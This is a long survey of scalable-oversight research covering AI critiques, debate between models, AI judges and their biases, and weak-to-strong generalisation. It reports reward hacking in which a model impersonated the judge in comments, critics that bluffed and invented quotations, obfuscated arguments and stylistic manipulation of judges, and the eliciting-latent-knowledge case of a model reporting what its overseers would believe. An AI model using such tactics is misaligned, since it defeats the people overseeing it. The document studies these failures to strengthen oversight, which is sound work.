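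Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which participants would have little knowledge to add. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An OpenAI model from 2023 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right, and the instructions taught them the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking for specific facts first.

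Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, while the model alone scored 75%. They ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but they must also have answered about 100 of the 576 it got right incorrectly, so they scored lower than the model overall.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the other half on the questions the model had got wrong. They also scored higher overall, 73% compared with 69%, but that difference could have been chance. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

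### AI critiques for human evaluators

A critique gives the evaluator a specific claim to check, such as "page 112 has no test with a low battery". Checking that claim takes much less work than searching 200 pages for whatever may be missing.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People given these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. When other people deliberately wrote misleading summaries, evaluators with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise.

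The researchers also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models grew. A model may therefore have relevant knowledge that never reaches the evaluator.

OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). A critique is hard to judge if nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of each altered program. OpenAI then used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

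CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the model, but the reviewers were typical of those who labelled ChatGPT's training data.

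The critic also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false ones, so the researchers generated 28 candidates for each program and chose the one with the highest combined score:

$$\text{score} = \text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques, mostly by deleting comments, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. So whether the person improved on the model depends on how much false alarms matter. They probably matter more in everyday use than in this test, where every program contained a known bug.

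A shared critique can also make evaluators' opinions more alike. When four people rated the conference paper mentioned earlier after reading the same AI critique, they gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, a much narrower range than the original 3 to 8. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* raises the possibility that the critique anchored them. Four ratings of one paper are too few to tell whether the ratings were more accurate or just less independent.

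### Dividing the work and showing only the evidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people for help only where an AI's confidence was low. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, and people working alone judged 75.1% correctly. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often its verdicts agreed. If agreement was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of several people instead. That applied to 280 sentences, on which people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

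They then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the uncertain sentences, only web search results with selected quotations clearly raised the average person's accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people over-relied on it and were less accurate than they were unaided. With the quotations and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

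Part of that last improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, experienced participants without any assistance brought the combined system to 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference for them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. The benefit that held up across rounds came from sending people the right sentences. This depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its mistakes, because people would not be sent the errors it made confidently.

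### Use by AI companies

Some companies have moved towards using AI critiques in training. OpenAI's CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. When OpenAI announced the model in June 2024, it said it was beginning to bring similar models into its data labellers' work. This is weaker evidence than a report of regular use would be, and it doesn't show how many errors the labellers now catch.

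In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was "no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. The claim covers only what companies have published, so some may use these protocols without disclosing it. It also depends on what counts as a protocol. Bodkin and colleagues quote a post by a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who wrote that staff had "really no choice" but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. He added that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Staff there do use AI to help them review AI, but he doesn't mention any test of whether they would notice a mistake that the second copy missed.

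## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

A single critic may overlook a serious mistake or invent one, and the person reading its critique often can't tell. Debate lets a second AI system reply to the critic, and training rewards each side for convincing the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions that people cannot judge directly.

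### How a dispute narrows to one point

Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave more true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. The two sides can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, as chess and Go programs do.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to check how long an express passport takes, rather than compare beaches, prices and weather. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has abandoned her own answer.

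A debate follows only one line of argument, but that line is informative if both sides are skilled, because each picks the reply most likely to win. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest answers win and training makes them more common. The trained system can then answer questions without holding a debate each time. As in RLHF, a reward model trained on people's verdicts can judge most of the training debates.

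### What perfect debaters could show a judge

Recursive reward modelling with one assistant asked whether an answer exists that survives every objection. Debate continues the alternation for many turns:

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2 \dots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

H is the judge's verdict on question q after the whole exchange. Alice can win if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good answer to it, and so on until the end. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm and asked which problems it could settle:

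| Set-up | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| The judge works alone | Those she can solve quickly (the class P) |
| One system offers a solution | Those whose solutions she can check quickly (NP) |
| Two systems debate, with more turns for longer questions | Those a computer could solve with limited memory, however long it took (PSPACE) |

Counting prime numbers shows how the last row works. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. She says four up to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, so Bob disputes the second half. She splits those three into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the first part. Two more splits leave her claiming that 9 is prime, which the judge knows is false because 9 is three times three. For a limit of a billion, 30 splits would be enough, and the judge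 would still test only one number.

The theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob must always know which half is wrong, however much computation that takes. It also assumes the judge is right about the final step. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach this limit.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which two agents competed to convince an image classifier by revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but, unlike debaters who write sentences, could not lie about what a pixel showed.

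### False arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which makes obfuscated arguments possible. In these, Alice breaks a false claim into smaller ones, at least one of which must be false, but neither side can work out which. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up unplanned in experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a false claim can win a debate, using the example of a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but he can only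 guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. After six rounds, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that he has picked the right range every time, so he will almost certainly lose the debate even though he is right.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever Bob fails to find a flaw in a long argument, because sound arguments would then lose too.

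In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides the question into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. This repeats until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice's reward at that last step, which is also Bob's loss, is:

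$$\text{reward} = a\,(z - p)$$

Here p is Bob's probability, and z is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. Alice sets a to 1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high and 0 if she thinks it is about right. In earlier rounds, the protocol tests Bob's probabilities against each other in a similar way.

Given the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one statement is false and that he has no idea which. Each statement is then 90% likely to be true, although Alice's overall claim is certainly false. If she picks a true statement, Bob was off by only 0.1 and she earns very little. She could earn more by picking the false one, but she can't find it either. An honest Alice does better against a dishonest Bob. If he assigns a probability of 0.2 to a claim she can prove, she earns 0.8.

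A truthful Alice can count on winning only under two conditions. She must be able to answer every smaller claim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is what most studies find. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, ρ is then 4, because the majority is certain to be overturned only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step is enough to make the argument fail if exactly one step is wrong. A programmer could make a case for her code more stable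 by adding overlapping tests.

A true argument that fails these conditions may lose. Failing them doesn't help a false argument, because an honest Bob can still keep Alice's average reward low. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true arguments.

The guarantees may be too weak for practical training. If Alice divides the question five times, her guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ⁶, or about 1 in 4,000 when ρ is 4 and 1 in a million when ρ is 10. Training would have to detect that small signal in a lot of noise. The theorem's limit on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims per division, and this factor is about a billion for ten claims. These are worst-case limits, and real debaters might do much better. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the original theorem's definition of stability and fixed it for the July 2026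 version.

### Experiments with hidden and visible evidence

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The earliest experiments found that debates of one or two turns did not help human judges answer questions about long stories from QuALITY, a dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used.

Three later studies had more varied results. Julian Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), held longer debates about the same kind of story. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had language models argue. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and images.

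| Study | Judges | Evidence | Judges' accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Hidden from the judge | Higher than with consultancy when skilled people debated, but GPT-4 debaters did not help |
| Khan and colleagues | People and weaker AI models | Hidden from the judge | Higher than with consultancy, but the advantage shrank when judges could read the story |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Weaker AI models | Visible in mathematics, code and logic | Slightly higher than with consultancy, and not consistently higher than without any advice |

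Debate has an advantage over consultancy when the judge hasn't read the story, because she knows only what the advisers quote. A consultant who defends a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces many of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote the missing passage. If the judge can read the whole story, the opponent has less to add.

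Part of debate's early success may therefore have come from retrieving text. The supervisor of a very capable system might have all the evidence and still not understand it, in which case quotations would help her much less.

These experiments also made one-sided advice look less useful than it can be. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would be right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead argued for the answer it preferred, and that answer was right 80% of the time, that judge would also be right 80% of the time.

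### When a critic makes the judge more accurate

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The judge, a weaker model, saw the full problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to defend an assigned position. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved the problem and argued for its solution. In the debates, another copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

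The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the reasoning itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
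|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judges' false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and hardly changed how often they rejected correct answers. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than reducing false negatives, because a false positive rewards a mistake, whereas a false negative only withholds a reward.

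Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. Both judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objections as if they were testimony.

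Five pairings are too few to establish this rule. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which might be a simpler explanation for the result.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single independent critique would have worked about as well with less computation. The judges' scores were also within three points of the critic's. A judge can safely follow the critic that closely only while the critic is honest, and nobody had trained these critics to win.

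### Training the debaters to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to debate. The model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions without an answer key. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as critic. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

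| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the answer key, a gain of two points. More importantly, accuracy held up for much longer with debate as training continued, while it fell with the judge alone. This helps developers who have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

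The model trained against the judge alone learned reward hacking, exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of solving problems. It added comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Training with debate did not produce this behaviour.

The critic also found weaknesses to exploit. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. This left less room to explain a subtle error. By the end of training, instructing the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it received more reward for finding fault. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

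Unlike in Elasky and colleagues' tests, an extra round helped here when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic then kept accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. Rebuttals may be more useful when the critic has learned to bluff. In these debates, the critic invented quotations and the solver answered with accusations in capital letters.

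### Judges with systematic errors

A judge's systematic errors are especially dangerous in debate, because the debaters choose which point a dispute ends on. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of the simple points that could decide a debate. If the points came up at random, she would get 5% of debates wrong. But a dishonest debater who has trained against her for thousands of rounds will steer towards the points she gets wrong. In the holiday example, a judge who wrongly believes that express passports take two months gives Alice the win.

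Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people who start with false beliefs. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half held a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two claims, read an exchange by copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little with a single adviser defending either claim (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

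The improvement is statistically significant, but a group that starts below 50% would also improve if everyone switched to guessing at random. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 participants ending up right, and a group guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Majority votes among several judges were somewhat more accurate, at 62.5%. Letting the judges discuss the debate before voting did not increase accuracy further. In 2025, an earlier trial of this kind by Rahman and colleagues also found that debate helped people assess controversial claims.

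Results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges had much less room to improve than the people did.

Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to its opening facts. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four techniques were similar, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used such a technique, and those who could were less likely to vote for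 that side.

The experiment probably overstates the danger of manipulation. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which made the examples unusually effective. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never did its job of pointing out the fallacies. The experiment doesn't show whether speaking order matters. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and two of them may have been easier.

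### AI persuasion of human judges

AI systems are already better at persuasion than most of the people who would judge them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change others' views on UK policy in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people's views 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

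The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Word limits also stopped Kenton and colleagues' critic from dominating, so they may be a useful safeguard in debates with human judges.

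These results count against consultancy, where nobody contradicts the adviser. They don't show how debate would fare, because both debaters would be equally skilled and each would attack the other's claims. The value of debate depends on whether skill helps the side with the truth more than the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues used policy questions, which have no agreed right answers, so they could measure how far people's views moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. Khan and colleagues used questions with known answers, and their judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But those judges could not see the story, and persuasive skill may have helped mainly by bringing out the right quotations.

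### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm where its developers plan to use it. Marie Buhl and colleagues outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), in which debate training is supposed to make a system honest. They write that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument assumes that debate supplies a reward developers can trust. It also makes assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

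The trustworthy reward has the most support, but all the clear successes with visible evidence come from code, logic and mathematics. Convergence means training settles on good strategies instead of cycling between tricks. Kenton and colleagues saw no obvious cycles, and both players seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training. Prover-estimator debate handles obfuscated arguments only if honest systems can make their case in a stable form, and nobody knows how often real research or engineering allows that.

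The hardest assumption to test may be that the system will explore honest arguments. Training can strengthen only the arguments the system tries, and a system acting to avoid becoming honest might never try honest ones. Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at nearly its usual level. They call this a mild test, since a learned harmful goal may be harder to train away than an instruction.

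*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. Safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI developers tend to write one after development to justify release. On that view, developers using a debate safety case would have to keep checking after release for new ways to mislead the judge, as the debaters and questions change.

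## AI judges and learning from weaker supervisors

Most of the debate experiments used AI models as judges, because training takes far more verdicts than people can give. AI judges can also replace people in ordinary training. Developers can train a strong model on labels from a supervisor who is often wrong, hoping it will learn the task and not the supervisor's mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

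In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model makes the comparisons that people make in RLHF. Constitutional AI used this method to make a model less harmful, with written principles to guide the judge. People still have to write the principles, which, like a rubric, can leave out something important. Constitutional AI also began with a phase of RLHF, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Somebody also has to choose the judge, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, that choice changed the medical model's final HealthBench score by about 4 points.

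Developers can choose between candidate judges by comparing each one's marks with people's marks on a validation set, a collection of answers that people have already marked. High overall agreement is not enough, because training will amplify any systematic errors the judge makes. The set is also limited to answers that people are able to mark, so a good result may not carry over to harder material.

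### Order, length, layout and wording

An AI judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Developers can test for this position bias by swapping the answers and asking again. If the judge picks the first-listed answer both times, its verdict depends on the order, and developers can count the comparison as a tie.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, cite earlier research that found position and length biases in AI judges. Their software, from the research organisation RAND, rewrites answers to test whether a judge's mark changes when it should. Some rewrites break the rubric, so the judge should reverse its verdict. Others add blank lines, paraphrase the answer, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content, so the mark should stay the same.

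None of the four judges tested was reliable throughout. All were fairly reliable on two sets of yes-or-no questions about safety, but they were less consistent at marking school essays from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave paraphrased essays the expected mark only 40% of the time. Most of its misses were probably small, since its essay marks were off by an average of 0.34 points. The judges did worst when only the layout had changed, except on one of the safety sets.

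The software also edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that each contained a violation. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations and the other three judges caught 14 each. Gemini wrongly rejected 4 of 16 records that the software had edited to meet the rubric, while the others wrongly rejected 1 each. Each test had 10 to 16 items, which is enough to reveal a weakness but too few to rank the judges. Preparing the tests also required a human reviewer to correct 14 of the 16 records with violations.

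### Marking difficult mathematics

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) compared two judges on 4,181 olympiad-level problems. Both had the reference answers, so they only had to decide whether a model's final answer was equivalent. One was Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model the benchmark's creators had trained for this purpose, and the other was GPT-5 mini.

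| Model | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |

Kimi K2 Thinking came first with one judge and Gemini 3 Pro with the other. The judges also differed more on harder problems. For Gemini, the difference was 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 on the hardest quarter.

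Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Excluding cases where the problem or its reference answer was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements. In one, it did not recognize that 1/2 + √93/6 equals (3 + √93)/6.

The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the two judges disagreed, which were about 8% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong. GPT-5's two scores differ by only one point because the disagreements went both ways. The totals imply that GPT-5 mini alone accepted roughly 190 answers and Omni-Judge alone roughly 150. If Omni-Judge had supplied the reward in training, most of those 150 verdicts would presumably have reinforced a wrong answer.

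GPT-5 mini did well at this task although it is a smaller version of the model it was marking. A weaker judge can therefore be good enough when it is given the right answer. But Ballon and colleagues also found mistakes that both judges made. Another 61 problems originally came with a picture, which was often missing from the dataset. For 28 of them, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so comparing the judges would have uncovered only one of these errors.

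### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on what it knows. If it believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will accept an answer that says so, even if both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models share mistakes, after allowing for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

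Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance, so 82% agreement gives a κ of 0 and 91% gives 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the measure also accounts for which wrong option each model favours and the probability it gives each option.

Nine AI judges marked written answers from other models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The researchers then controlled for accuracy, because more accurate models might also resemble good judges more, and the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

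Researchers already knew that models tend to favour their own writing, so they often use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough if the two models make similar mistakes. A panel of judges has the same weakness, as did the physicians who had all learned from one outdated guideline.

Models' mistakes may also be growing more similar as the models improve. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. If this continues, AI judges will increasingly overlook the same things just as people become less able to check them. However, the evidence comes from older models answering multiple-choice questions, and it is correlational because nobody has a good way to make a model's mistakes less similar without also changing its ability.

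### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Shared mistakes are less of a problem if a model can learn to do better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by using a small language model in place of a human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling for the student's.

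The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or one half. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

A student can do better than its labels because it learned a great deal before it saw them. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether code does what a user asked. The labels then only have to show the model which of its abilities to use, and even flawed labels may be enough for that. Results varied widely by task:

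| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A reward for confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 40% when the gap was small | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
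| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training on the text of the answers first, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The last task, which RLHF depends on, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

The reward for confidence encourages the student to keep its own prediction even when the label contradicts it. This helped most when the student was far more capable than its supervisor, but it worked slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It could also reinforce the student's confident mistakes.

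Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through all the labels once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that peak required correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the errors, but Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the experiment may be too optimistic. The large models had probably been trained on human writing about many of the tasks, but no such writing explains how to do tasks that no person can do. Human errors may also be much easier for large models to copy than small models' errors, because large models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people think and say but have little practice at imitating small models.

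### Better labels and easier questions

Later experiments found gains of similar size in other models. In 180 training runs by Goel and colleagues, average accuracy was 79.2% for supervisors, 82.5% for students and 86.3% for the ceiling models. Based on these averages, the students recovered 46% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling (the PGR). Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. They correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, so training on the supervisor's labels gave them new knowledge as well as drawing out what they already knew.

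Much of the other work tries to select the labels worth learning from. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) compared students trained on all of a weak model's worked solutions with students trained on a selection. Across three supervisors, the selection raised accuracy by 4.6 to 13.9 points. Choosing only solutions with correct final answers, which a real supervisor couldn't do, raised it by 6.2 to 17.4 points. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to identify questions the strong model can already answer, where weak labels may do more harm than good.

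A student with several weak supervisors can start by learning from the examples on which they agree. The method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) does this, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without any information about which one was best. But supervisors who share a false belief also agree, so the initial examples can contain the systematic errors that are hardest to remove.

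Theoretical work suggests that more labels are unlikely to remove a supervisor's systematic mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports recent theoretical results in which students inherit these mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct the errors. In the statistical model of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer even with unlimited data.

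Easy-to-hard generalisation avoids wrong labels by having the supervisor label only the cases she can judge reliably. The student has to extend what it learns to harder ones. For instance, a physician might label cases in which a patient takes two drugs, and the student would have to judge cases in which a patient takes eight. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues found that models that had learned from easy questions often did almost as well on hard questions as models that had learned from hard ones. But people already knew the answers to the hard questions, so the models' original training text may have contained that knowledge.

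### The truth or what the labeller would say

A student that answers every easy question correctly may still have learned to predict what the physician would say rather than to report what is true, because the two give different answers only when the physician is wrong.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may detect the theft in its internal calculations, but people who see only the camera image would say the diamond is safe. If they train the system by rewarding answers that seem right to them, it may learn to describe what they would believe.

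Systematic errors make this outcome more likely. Suppose physicians label 1,000 statements about drugs, and an outdated guideline makes them wrong on 50. A model that reports the truth matches 950 labels, while one that predicts the physicians' answers can match all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second model. If the 50 errors were random, no model could predict them, and both models would match about 950 labels.

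If training fails to favor truthful answers, the model may still contain the knowledge needed to give them. Burns and colleagues found some evidence of this on a subset of the language questions. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read answers from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model that had first learned from weak labels. The second figure was clearly higher than the accuracy of that model's own answers. But training the probe required correct labels, which a supervisor of a superhuman system would lack.

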